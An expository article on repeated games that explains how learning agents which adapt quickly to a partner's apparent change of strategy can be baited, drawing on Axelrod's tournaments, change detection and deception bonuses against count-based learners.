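# Fast adaptation to a partner's changes as an opening for manipulation

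## Repeated dilemmas, partners who change, and agents that learn

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players meet repeatedly and can base their actions on what happened before. Suppliers and their customers play such games, as do neighbouring states and programs that trade with each other daily. When one player's behaviour changes, the other has to judge whether the change will last. Here, the agent is the player making that judgement, and the partner is the one who may have changed or may only be pretending. If the agent is quick to believe in a change, it gives partners a reason to pretend, but if it waits longer it misses partners who have really changed. The problem combines older questions about how self-interested players come to cooperate and how a player learns from another's past behaviour.

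### Two games

The standard model of repeated dilemmas is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points each player receives, with the agent's points listed first. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in his computer tournaments around 1980, and Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) call them conventional in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*.

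| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent scores more by defecting whatever the partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also leave them worse off than cooperating, with an average of 2.5 points each per round.

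The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) discusses this game alongside the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but hunting the stag is still risky because the other may go after a hare.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
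|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who thinks the partner will join in with probability *p* expects 4*p* points from hunting the stag and a guaranteed 3 from the hare, so the stag is worth the risk only when *p* exceeds three quarters. A partner who has won the agent's trust gains nothing in that round by breaking it, since deserting for a hare brings 3 points and staying brings 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same betrayal brings 5 instead of 3. That is why most work on feigned cooperation uses games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by betraying a partner's trust.

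### What repetition changes

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, nothing a player does can affect how the other treats it later. In the repeated game, another round follows each one with probability δ, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. A partner facing an agent that never forgives a defection earns 3 a round by cooperating, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). If it defects from the start, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much when δ is at least one half, which means an expected length of at least two rounds.

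The uncertain ending matters to this argument. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and the reasoning runs all the way back to the start. (People do not behave like this. In long games of known length they play much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds.)

García and van Veelen (2018) give the general result, the folk theorem, in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. When δ is large enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least the mutual-defection payoff can arise in equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Both players always defecting is one of these equilibria, so repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely.

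Four simple strategies come up throughout this literature. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit for two tats defects only when the partner has defected twice in a row. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability after the partner defects. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects forever.

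Leniency protects against accidents, but a partner can exploit it. Someone who defects in every second round against tit for two tats never triggers retaliation and earns alternately 5 and 3 points, an average of 4. Against generous tit for tat with forgiveness rate *q*, the same alternation earns 5 in one round and an average of 3*q* in the next. This is more than the 6 points from two rounds of steady cooperation when *q* exceeds one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for the safe degree of generosity also gives one third for these payoffs, although the entry gives the figure as 25 per cent.

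Tit for tat became famous through Axelrod's tournaments. In the first, 14 invited programs and one random one played 200 rounds against each other and against copies of themselves. Tit for tat scored highest, and it did so again in a second tournament with 63 entries. It did less well when Rapoport and colleagues split the first tournament's programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these contests, while the program that had originally come second won 30 per cent. García and van Veelen argue that no strategy can stay on top permanently, because in an evolving population some sequence of newcomers can displace any equilibrium. Since the best rule depends on the partner, an agent has a reason to learn what kind of partner it has.

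### Reciprocators and best-response learners

Tit for tat and its relatives are reciprocators, which reply to the partner's moves by a fixed rule without estimating what kind of partner they face. A best-response learner uses the history of play to build an opponent model, an estimate of the partner's strategy, goals or type. It then plays the best response, which is whatever earns the most against a partner who fits the model. Suppose the model predicts that the partner will cooperate nine times in ten after the agent cooperates, and one time in ten after the agent defects. Steady cooperation then earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a round on average and steady defection earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. If the model instead predicts that the partner will toss a coin each round, defection earns 3 on average and cooperation earns 1.5, so the agent defects.

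Axelrod's first tournament suggests how much a reciprocator gives up. Tit for tat scored 441 points against the random program, while constant defection would have scored about 600. But an early learner in the same tournament, Downing, which estimated how responsive its opponent had been to its own moves, averaged only 391 points a match, compared with 504 for tit for tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two versions of Downing finished ahead of tit for tat in a later tournament, in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered. Modelling the partner seems most useful when single moves are unreliable evidence.

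The two kinds of agent can be exploited in different ways. A reciprocator holds no beliefs, so a partner cannot mislead it. But the partner can study its rule and look for gaps, such as the unpunished defections that tit for two tats allows. Tit for tat leaves little to exploit. It never outscores its partner, but no opponent in the first tournament beat it by more than 5 points, the margin from one unanswered defection.

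A best-response learner acts on predictions about its partner, and the partner supplies the evidence for them. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study the simplest such learner, which counts the partner's past actions and plays whatever would have earned the most against them. In the stag hunt, if the partner has hunted stag eight times and hare twice, this learner hunts stag, because stag would have earned 32 points and hare 30. After seven stags and three hares, it hunts hare, which would have earned 30 points to stag's 28. A partner who knows the rule can therefore choose its own actions to determine which one the learner hunts.

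In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that only counts its partner's past moves cannot be lured into cooperating, because defection is the better reply whatever the partner has done before. An agent has a reason to cooperate only if it predicts how its partner will respond to its moves, and the partner can then shape that prediction too.

### Points of comparison

One baseline for measuring how much an agent loses to manipulation is its minimax value, the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. An agent can guarantee itself 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting and 3 in the stag hunt by always hunting hare. Some games require randomness, such as matching pennies, where one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. A clever opponent can beat any predictable choice, but tossing a fair coin guarantees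 an average of 0.

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by openly committing to a fixed, possibly randomised strategy if the other player best-responds to it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates it with a small game, written with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row earns more from Up whether Column plays Left or Right, so without commitment she plays Up, Column responds with Left, and each gets 1. If Row can commit to Down, Column prefers Right and Row gets 2. She does even better by committing to play Down slightly more than half the time, because Column still prefers Right and Row's average payoff approaches 2.5, her Stackelberg value. Column knows the odds, so Row isn't deceiving him, and Ahmadi and colleagues therefore use this value as the benchmark for honest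 play. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to fixed odds in every round earns a player only 1, because the other player defects whatever the odds are.

An agent's regret is how many more points it would have scored by playing the best single action in every round, given the moves its partner actually made. Suppose an agent hunted hare for ten rounds and earned 30 points, while its partner hunted stag in eight of them. Hunting stag every round would have earned the agent 32 points, so its regret is 2. Computer scientists call a learning rule no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

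The definition of regret holds the partner's moves fixed, which can be badly misleading when the partner responds to the agent. Two hundred rounds of mutual cooperation with tit for tat earn 600 points. Defecting against those same 200 cooperative moves would have earned 1,000, so the regret is 400. But an agent that defected throughout would have earned only 204 points against tit for tat, with zero regret. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) raises a related objection to UCB1, a standard learning rule that adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried. UCB1's no-regret guarantee applies when the odds of each option's rewards are fixed, but rewards produced by another player are not evidence of fixed odds.

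### Learning in the weights and learning in context

An agent built on a neural network can learn at two speeds. Training changes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, usually over many episodes of play. A network that reads the history of the current episode can also adapt within that episode without changing its weights, because each move depends on what has happened so far. Researchers call this in-context learning, and large language models do it too.

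Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained networks of this kind on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In their main set-up, half the episodes paired a network with another learner and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The network received no label for its partner and had to infer the strategy from play.

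In a separate test, the researchers trained a network against the fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify its opponent and settle on a best response within the episode. They then froze its weights and trained a second network against it. The frozen network still adapted to the moves it saw, and the second network learned to exploit that adaptation. Freezing the weights therefore does not make a best-response learner reciprocate. The frozen agent also starts each episode afresh, while its partner may keep learning across episodes.

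### Genuine and feigned switches

A partner that is learning will routinely change its strategy. Other changes are more abrupt. A developer may retrain or replace a program, a firm may put a new negotiator on an old contract, and a partner with new goals may find cooperation worthwhile for the first time. A lasting change in strategy is a genuine switch, while a feigned switch is a temporary change made to draw a response that the partner then exploits. Ahmadi and colleagues give the everyday example of a pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money and then plays well.

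A genuine switch to cooperation and a feigned one can begin with the same moves. Suppose a partner who has long cooperated in only one round in ten now cooperates three times running. If nothing had changed, the chance of this would be one in a thousand, so the agent can soon be fairly sure that something has. But it can't tell from those rounds which kind of switch it is seeing, because a reformed partner and a patient pretender would both have cooperated in all three. If the agent thought a genuine switch twice as likely as a feigned one beforehand, it should still think so afterwards. A longer run of cooperation is evidence against pretenders who would have defected by then, but not against those prepared to wait.

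The agent could try to learn more by provoking the partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that tit for tat cannot distinguish between strategies that never defect first, because they all keep cooperating with it. The entry describes a three-move test that distinguishes between a list of familiar strategies, but the test opens with a defection, after which grim trigger never cooperates again. Li, whose program won a later rerun of Axelrod's tournament, chose instead to play tit for tat for six rounds and accept a less precise identification. Even a probe that sacrifices cooperation may reveal little about a partner who is pretending, because a partner who plans to defect later can respond now exactly as a sincere cooperator would.

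## Responding quickly versus being hard to bait

A few good rounds can't show an agent whether its partner is sincere, but the agent still has to decide how many to ask for before it starts to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, describe a tradeoff between adapting to many kinds of partner and giving none of them a reason to exploit the agent. (Their learning algorithm, LAFF, aims at both.) The argument that quick agents are easy to bait has three premises:

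1. The agent judges its partner by recent behaviour.
2. The partner can fake that behaviour for less than it gains by doing so.
3. The gain comes from the agent's own response.

If all three are true, an agent that responds sooner is cheaper to deceive, and more partners will find it worth trying.

### Where the premises hold

The simple learner that counts all of its partner's past actions gives the first round as much weight as the latest, so it adapts more slowly as the history grows. If its partner in the stag hunt has hunted hare ten times, this learner hunts stag only after seeing the partner hunt stag more than thirty times. After a hundred hare hunts, it needs to see more than three hundred stag hunts. Baiting such an agent takes a very long time, but a partner who reforms late has to wait just as long. An agent has to give old evidence less weight to notice genuine switches in reasonable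 time, but then its partner's bad record no longer protects it much from being baited.

Whether a partner gains by faking cooperation depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, if an agent defects until its partner has convinced it to cooperate, the partner earns 0 points for each round of faked cooperation instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. Betraying the agent once it cooperates earns 5 points instead of 1, so a single betrayal outweighs three rounds of faking and exactly offsets four. The incentive to fake is clearest when the agent already cooperates while deciding whether to trust its partner, because the partner then earns 3 points a round for looking reliable. In the stag hunt, faking doesn't benefit the partner, because deserting an agent that trusts it earns less than continuing to cooperate.

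The partner's gain clearly comes from the agent's response. Against an agent that always defects, a partner can earn at most 1 point a round, and pretending to cooperate only loses points. The gain begins when the agent starts to cooperate and ends when it stops, so the speed of both changes matters. The argument above considers only how fast the agent starts.

### How long to wait

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what waiting can achieve. The agent waits for *k* good rounds before it trusts a partner who seems to have switched. Half of these apparent switches are genuine, and in those cases the agent loses 2 points in missed cooperation for each round it waits. The other half come from impatient pretenders, who each have a 0.6 probability of keeping up the act through any given round of waiting. A pretender who lasts all *k* rounds betrays the agent, who then loses *L* points.

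The expected loss from delay is 0.5 × 2 × *k*, or *k*. The expected loss from betrayal is 0.5 × 0.6^*k* × *L*. The table shows the sum of the two for different waits. Its last column covers a case in which half of the pretenders have unlimited patience.

| Rounds of waiting | Betrayal costs 8 | Betrayal costs 20 | Betrayal costs 20, half of pretenders patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
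| 1 | **3.40** | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 5.60 | **8.80** |
| 3 | 3.86 | **5.16** | 9.08 |
| 4 | 4.52 | 5.30 | 9.65 |

The agent should wait one round when betrayal loses it 8 points, three rounds when it loses 20, and only eight rounds when it loses 200. The best wait grows slowly because each extra round gets rid of 40 per cent of the remaining pretenders. The share of genuine switches matters at least as much as the size of the loss. If nine in ten switches are genuine and betrayal loses the agent 20 points, it does best by not waiting at all.

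If every pretender has unlimited patience, the expected loss is *k* + 0.5 × *L*, and waiting only adds to it. If half of them have unlimited patience, the agent should wait two rounds instead of three, even though its expected loss is higher. Waiting filters out only the pretenders who give up, so it is less useful when there are fewer of them.

The 0.6 is the least realistic number in the model. A pretender who knows that the agent waits three rounds can cooperate for three rounds. Whether it will do so depends on how much it gives up in those rounds, which the agent can influence by how it behaves while it waits.

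### Making the partner pay for the wait

Suppose the agent defects throughout a probation of *k* rounds, then cooperates, and restarts the probation as soon as the partner defects. A baiter who cooperates through the probation and then defects once earns 5 points every *k* + 1 rounds, an average of 5/(*k* + 1). This is 2.5 points for a one-round probation, 1.67 for two rounds and 1.25 for three. At four rounds it falls to 1, the same as the baiter would get by defecting every round. All of these averages are below the 3 points a round from lasting cooperation. If the baiter also cooperates for a while after the probation, its average rises towards 3 the longer it waits to defect, but never reaches it.

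These averages assume that play goes on indefinitely. If the game may end soon, a partner cares more about getting 5 points immediately. A one-round probation deters betrayal only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. For longer probations, the chance must be at least one half, the same as for an agent that never forgives.

Probation can also keep out a partner that has genuinely switched, which the averages don't show. Suppose the partner has switched to tit for tat. It cooperates once, meets a defection and defects in reply, so it never cooperates twice in a row. Any probation longer than one round keeps this partner out, and the agent then loses the 2 points assumed in the waiting model in each round of mutual defection. The partners who pass are willing to cooperate while the agent exploits them, and they include any baiters who expect to profit later.

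### Starting to trust and ceasing to trust

Upgrade speed is how fast the agent starts to trust after good behaviour, and downgrade speed is how fast it stops after bad behaviour. Suppose the agent needs *k* good rounds to start cooperating and then tolerates *d* bad rounds before it stops. A partner that repeatedly cooperates for *k* rounds and then defects for *d* averages 5*d*/(*k* + *d*) points per round, which beats lasting cooperation when *d* is more than one and a half times *k*. If the agent takes ten rounds to start and ten to stop, this partner averages 2.5 points, the same as if the agent took one round for each. Slowing both speeds by the same factor therefore lengthens each cycle but doesn't make the agent less profitable to bait.

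Tit for tat switches to defection and back to cooperation as fast as a rule can, but is very hard to exploit. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove that in any symmetric game with two players and two actions, no opponent can lead it by more than the largest gap possible in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, that is 5 points in total, however long the game lasts and even if the opponent knows the rule. The partner gains a 5-point lead by defecting while tit for tat cooperates. Tit for tat then defects, and the partner can get it to cooperate again only by cooperating while it defects, which erases the lead.

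The guarantee has limits. Duersch and colleagues describe a three-action game in which an opponent gains 8 points on tit for tat every three rounds by cycling through the actions. Tit for tat can also score poorly even when its opponent's lead is small. Against a partner that always defects, it earns 199 points over 200 rounds, compared with 600 under mutual cooperation.

Tit for two tats starts cooperating as quickly as tit for tat but takes longer to stop, so a partner that defects every second round can exploit it. That partner averages 4 points per round while tit for two tats averages 1.5, a gap of 500 points over 200 rounds. The table compares the two rules with a three-round probation, each facing a partner that repeats the bait described above.

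| Agent's rule | Good rounds before it cooperates | Bad rounds before it stops | Baiter's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tit for two tats | 1 | 2 in a row | 4 | 1.5 |
| Three-round probation | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The agent on the last row does well out of being baited, because it defects against three cooperative moves for every betrayal it suffers. In this game, slow downgrading does the damage, and quick upgrading is fairly safe if the agent also downgrades quickly. (Some safeguards rely on the same asymmetry after a betrayal.)

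### Two programs that looked for easy partners

Axelrod's tournaments show how a lenient strategy can fail when other players try to exploit it. Nobody entered tit for two tats in the first tournament, though it would have won, and the entrants to the second knew this. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second tournament, but it finished only 24th of 63 because other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents.

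One of these was TESTER, by David Gladstein. According to the documentation of Axelrod, an open-source library of strategies, TESTER defects on the first move. If its opponent ever defects, TESTER responds by cooperating and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise it soon starts alternating between cooperation and defection, a pattern that tit for two tats never punishes. Against tit for tat, TESTER's opening defection draws one defection in return, so each player has 5 points after two rounds instead of the 6 that mutual cooperation would have given them, and both cooperate from then on.

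TESTER also exploited three revised versions of Downing, the learner from the first tournament. These versions found that TESTER cooperated a little over half the time after they had cooperated, and calculated that they should keep cooperating. They would have done better to defect at once, because TESTER would then have apologised. Their estimates described TESTER's behaviour towards a lenient opponent accurately enough, but didn't cover how it would treat a stricter one.

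TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, waited longer, usually cooperating for the first one or two dozen moves before trying a defection. In the Axelrod library's version of its code, the chance of defecting against a cooperative opponent starts at about 5 per cent a round and rises towards 25 per cent as the opponent fails to retaliate. It never defects twice in a row while it is averaging at least 2.25 points a round. An opponent that never retaliates would eventually face a defection about every fifth round, and would then average 2.4 points a round to TRANQUILIZER's 3.4.

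Neither program did well overall. TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th, because their gains from lenient opponents did not make up for the retaliation they provoked elsewhere. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) have since got the surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times, as described in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the replays. TESTER rose to 36th on average scores, one of only two programs to move by ten places, but remained in the bottom half.

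Axelrod found that he could predict a program's overall score from its results against just five opponents, including TESTER and TRANQUILIZER. In the reconstruction, results against the same five account for about 96 per cent of the variation in scores. The prediction combines all five results, and TESTER's adds the least, so it doesn't show that coping with TESTER and TRANQUILIZER was the key to success. Still, the tournament rewarded programs that could deal with probing as well as with steady cooperation.

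The reconstruction also shows that instant retaliation becomes a handicap when moves can go wrong by accident. Knight and colleagues added a 1 per cent chance of error to every move, and average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. After an error, two tit for tat players take turns punishing each other until another error interrupts them, and they average 2.5 points instead of 3. A program by Otto Borufsen overtook tit for tat in this tournament, after coming second to it in the replays without errors, where it won 31 per cent of the time. Borufsen's program usually copies its opponent's last move, but it breaks up long runs of retaliation and checks every 25 moves whether its opponent looks random or hostile. It therefore responds to single moves immediately but judges its opponent's type much more slowly.

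### Detecting a change in noisy behaviour

Statisticians study how to tell a real change from chance variation in a field called quickest change detection. A detector monitors a series of observations whose probability distribution changes at an unknown moment, and raises an alarm once the evidence passes a threshold. It should detect the change quickly but rarely raise false alarms, and these goals conflict. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which a detector takes 60 samples to detect a small shift in an average. A lower threshold would have caught the shift much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th sample.

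The standard method, CuSum, keeps a running score. An observation raises the score if it is more likely after the change than before, and lowers it if it is less likely. The score never drops below zero, and CuSum signals a change when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose an unreformed partner cooperates in one round in ten and a reformed one in nine rounds in ten. CuSum then amounts to adding a point for each cooperation and subtracting one for each defection. With a threshold of three points, the agent notices a reformed partner after 3.6 rounds on average and wrongly trusts an unreformed one about once in 1,020 rounds. Raising the threshold to four increases the average delay to 4.8 rounds and reduces false alarms to about one in 9,220 rounds.

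The agent has made false alarms nine times rarer by taking just over one more round to respond. More generally, an agent can be both quick and reliable when noise is the only problem. For a fixed change, the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms, divided by a measure of how much evidence each observation provides.

Waiting longer before responding protects an agent much less against a pretender than against accidental runs of cooperation. Raising the threshold from three rounds to four forces the pretender to cooperate for one more round, which loses it a single point if the agent is defecting in the meantime. A longer wait makes accidental runs exponentially rarer, but the points a pretender loses rise only in proportion to the length of the run. When a pretender sets off the alarm, the detection is technically correct, since the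 partner's behaviour did change. However, the standard theory assumes that the new behaviour will last whether or not the alarm sounds, while a feigned switch lasts only until the agent responds.

A partner can also do the opposite and hide a change for the worse. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an adversary who knows how rare the detector's false alarms have to be and makes its change in behaviour correspondingly small. The detection delay then no longer follows the logarithmic rule and can grow in direct proportion to the time between false alarms, which leaves the detector of little use.

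This stealth limits how much harm the adversary can do at any moment. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyze this trade-off for a continuous signal, measuring damage as the size of the change multiplied by the time it goes unnoticed. If the detector is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 units of time on average, their formulas imply that a change of size 1 goes unnoticed for about 15 units and does about 15 units of damage. A change of 0.03 goes unnoticed for about 2,560 and does 77, while a change of 0.001 goes unnoticed for about 9,400 but does only 9. The adversary therefore does the most damage with a change small enough to pass for noise for a long time but large enough to do harm in that time. TRANQUILIZER's occasional defections follow the same logic, and they work best on agents that are slow to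 downgrade a partner.

In these models the adversary sticks to one kind of behaviour. But in a repeated game, a partner can watch how the agent reacts and adjust, and the agent can also test the partner and adjust.

### What testing a partner can cost

An agent can learn some facts about a partner only by taking a risk. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, point out that no learning algorithm can guarantee a best reply both to grim trigger and to a partner that always cooperates. The best reply to the unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, which earns 5 points a round, while the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate in every round, which earns 3. The agent can tell the two apart only by defecting, and after a single defection grim trigger defects in every later round.

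An agent that never defects gets 3 points a round from either partner. An agent that defects once as a test can then get 5 points a round from the unconditional cooperator, but only 1 from grim trigger. In a long game with these payoffs, the test is worth making only if the agent thinks its partner is more likely to be an unconditional cooperator than to be playing grim trigger.

Powers and Shoham suggest two ways around the problem. The agent can limit its guarantee to partners who don't punish a mistake forever, for example those who respond only to the agent's last few moves. Or it can aim for the best average achievable after some initial sequence of moves, so that a mistake made while exploring doesn't count against it. Even then, it may need a long time to learn. A partner who responds to the agent's last ten moves in a two-action game can react differently to each of 1,024 histories,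 and the agent may have to try them all.

A learning agent can still do poorly with a partner that holds no grudges if the partner is learning too. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, consider partners who always allow a fresh start. If the agent commits to one action for good, its long-run average payoff will be the same as if it had played that action from the beginning, whatever happened before. They prove that in some games every learning algorithm still falls short against some partner of this kind. The partner can keep increasing the time the agent must stay with an action before the partner settles down, so the agent never learns what the action is worth.

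This can happen without intent to deceive. Suppose both players score only when their actions match, and the partner is the simple learner that counts past actions. If the agent has played one action for 100 rounds, it must play another for more than 100 before the partner follows. An agent that tries the new action for only 50 rounds scores nothing in those rounds and may wrongly conclude that the partner will never cooperate on it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Loftin and Oliehoek show that the worst-case shortfall is at least about 0.06 a round in a game with three actions, and that this lower bound approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

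## Bait-and-switch against agents that predict from past behaviour

A partner who knows how an agent learns can use a bait-and-switch, behaving one way to shape the agent's expectation and then switching to profit from its response. Ahmadi and colleagues study this tactic against what they call count-based learners, which choose each move purely from how many times the partner has played each action. The order of those actions doesn't matter, except that a learner with limited memory counts only the most recent rounds.

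The standard example is the simple learner from the earlier sections, which plays whatever would have earned the most against the partner's past actions. This rule, which computer scientists call follow the leader, is ideal if the partner's next action is a random draw from its past ones. A bait-and-switch exploits the agent's assumption that it is.

### Honest play and the deception bonus

Ahmadi and colleagues compare what a partner gains by deception with the Stackelberg value, their benchmark for honest play, which lets a player randomise at announced odds. Earlier models often treat randomising itself as deception, for example when they represent bluffing in simplified poker. Ahmadi and colleagues regard it only as unpredictability, which a player needs in games like matching pennies.

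The deception bonus is what the best sequence of actions earns beyond that benchmark:

deception bonus = highest total from any sequence of actions − number of rounds × Stackelberg value

The first term takes account of how the learner reacts to the sequence as it unfolds.

One of their games shows how baiting works. The table lists the agent's points first, as before. The action names are added here for readability. *B* can be any number above 1.

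| | Partner baits | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent guards** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent trusts** | 1, 0 | 0, *B* |

An agent that follows the leader trusts its partner when it has seen more baits than takes, and guards otherwise. (A tiny addition to one of the agent's payoffs makes it guard when the counts are equal.) Here is what happens if *B* is 6 and the partner alternates.

| Round | Baits and takes so far | Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
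|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Guards | Baits | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | Trusts | Takes | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Guards | Baits | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | Trusts | Takes | 0 | 6 |

In any single round, the partner earns more by taking than by baiting. A partner who considers only the current round will therefore take every time and get 1 point a round from an agent that always guards. Alternating between baiting and taking earns *B*/2 points a round on average, which is more than 1 when *B* exceeds 2.

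Yet the deception bonus in this game is close to zero. The partner could announce that it will bait at random, slightly more than half the time. The agent would then trust it in every round, and the partner would average almost *B*/2 without deception. The deception does hurt the agent, which would get about half a point a round under the announced odds but gets nothing from the alternating partner, because that partner baits only when the agent is guarding.

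### Games where deception beats honesty

In another of their games, the partner does much better by deception. The game is matching pennies, which the agent wins if the coins match, except that the agent can also sit out a round. Sitting out earns the agent a tiny positive amount and the partner nothing.

An honest partner can do no better than toss a fair coin, which averages 0 points a round, because the agent would exploit any bias. A partner that alternates between tails and heads does better. The agent opens with heads and loses to tails. It has now seen one tail, so it plays tails and loses to heads. The counts are then equal, so it sits out the third round, in which the partner plays tails. That puts tails ahead, so the agent plays tails in the fourth round and loses to heads. From then on it alternates between sitting out and losing, so the partner averages half a point a round. The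 deception bonus is therefore about 50 points after 100 rounds and 500 after 1,000.

A variant gives the partner a third action, which wins *B* points from the agent if the agent is sitting out. The partner can play one tail and one head to make the agent sit out, and then collect *B*. This works only once, because the agent never sits out again after such a loss. The agent must then guess heads or tails in every round, and a partner who can predict its guesses wins a point every round instead of every other round. Over *T* rounds the partner earns *T* − 1 + *B*, while the best honest total is close to zero. The bonus has no upper limit, because *B* can be any size.

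### Short and long memories

A learner with a short memory updates quickly, so a partner needs fewer baits to win its trust. Suppose an agent in the bait-and-take game has seen only takes. If it remembers three rounds, the partner needs two baits. If it remembers 21 rounds, the partner needs 11. If it remembers everything and has seen 100 takes, the partner needs 101.

The agent with the longer memory is also slower to notice the betrayal. The agent that remembers three rounds loses out twice after two baits before it guards again, and the one that remembers 21 rounds loses out 11 times after 11 baits. The partner averages *B*/2 in both cases, so in an endless game, a longer memory lengthens each cycle without making the bait less profitable, just as slowing both upgrades and downgrades does.

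A longer memory does help if the game may end soon, because the partner has to bait for longer before it earns anything. Against an agent that has seen only takes, repeating *k* baits followed by *k* takes beats always taking only if δ^*k* is greater than 1/(*B* − 1), where δ is the chance of another round. If *B* is 6 and δ is 0.9, the plan is better with up to 15 baits, which corresponds to a memory of 29 rounds. If δ is 0.8, the limit is seven baits, or a memory of 13 rounds.

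An agent that best-responds to its partner's last move has the shortest possible memory, one round, and can lose almost every round. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers competitive games like rock-paper-scissors, where every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The manipulator knows that the agent best-responds to the last move, but doesn't know the rules of the game and never sees the score. It learns which actions beat which by playing each one once and noting the agent's reply in the following round. In rock-paper-scissors, it wins every round after the first four. For example, after playing rock, it knows the agent will play paper, so it plays scissors. Scissors wins that round and also baits the agent into playing rock in the next, so the manipulator needs no separate rounds for baiting.

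Like simple programs, people can have short memories. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) found that people playing rock-paper-scissors respond weakly to their opponent's recent habits, with the last three to five moves perhaps having the most influence. The number of moves that mattered varied with the player and the opponent, so a manipulator would have to estimate it for each person.

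An agent can also combine a long memory with a test for sudden changes. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, the partner first makes one of the agent's options unusually rewarding, then changes its own play so that the option is bad for the agent and good for the partner. A UCB1 learner sticks with the option because its average reward is still high. In a game designed to favour this trap, the partner gained about 55,000 points over 200,000 rounds compared with honest play. When the agent tested for changes, it escaped the trap after three rounds, and the partner scored about 530 points less than with honest play. These are averages over only five runs, and in the paper's random matrix games the deception lost points even against the undefended learner.

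### Learners with no regret

Follow the leader is not a no-regret rule, as Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) note in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. In the bait-and-take game, the baited agent earns nothing, but always guarding or always trusting would have earned it half a point a round against the same moves. The standard no-regret alternative is multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards the actions that would have done best so far. Each action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power η*S*, where *S* is the total the action would have earned and η is the step size, which sets how fast the agent learns. If η is 0.1, an action 10 points ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely, and one 50 points ahead is about 148 times as likely.

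Multiplicative weights belongs to a broader class called mean-based learners, defined in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026). In a game of *T* rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ if that action's total payoff is more than γ*T* behind another's. For a good learner, γ shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Because such an agent rarely plays an action that is well behind, it can take a long time to switch away from one that is well ahead.

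A partner can exploit this slowness even if the agent ends up with no regret. Here is an invented game in which the agent has three actions.

| | Partner baits | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent relies on partner** | 0.1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent stays neutral** | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent guards** | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |

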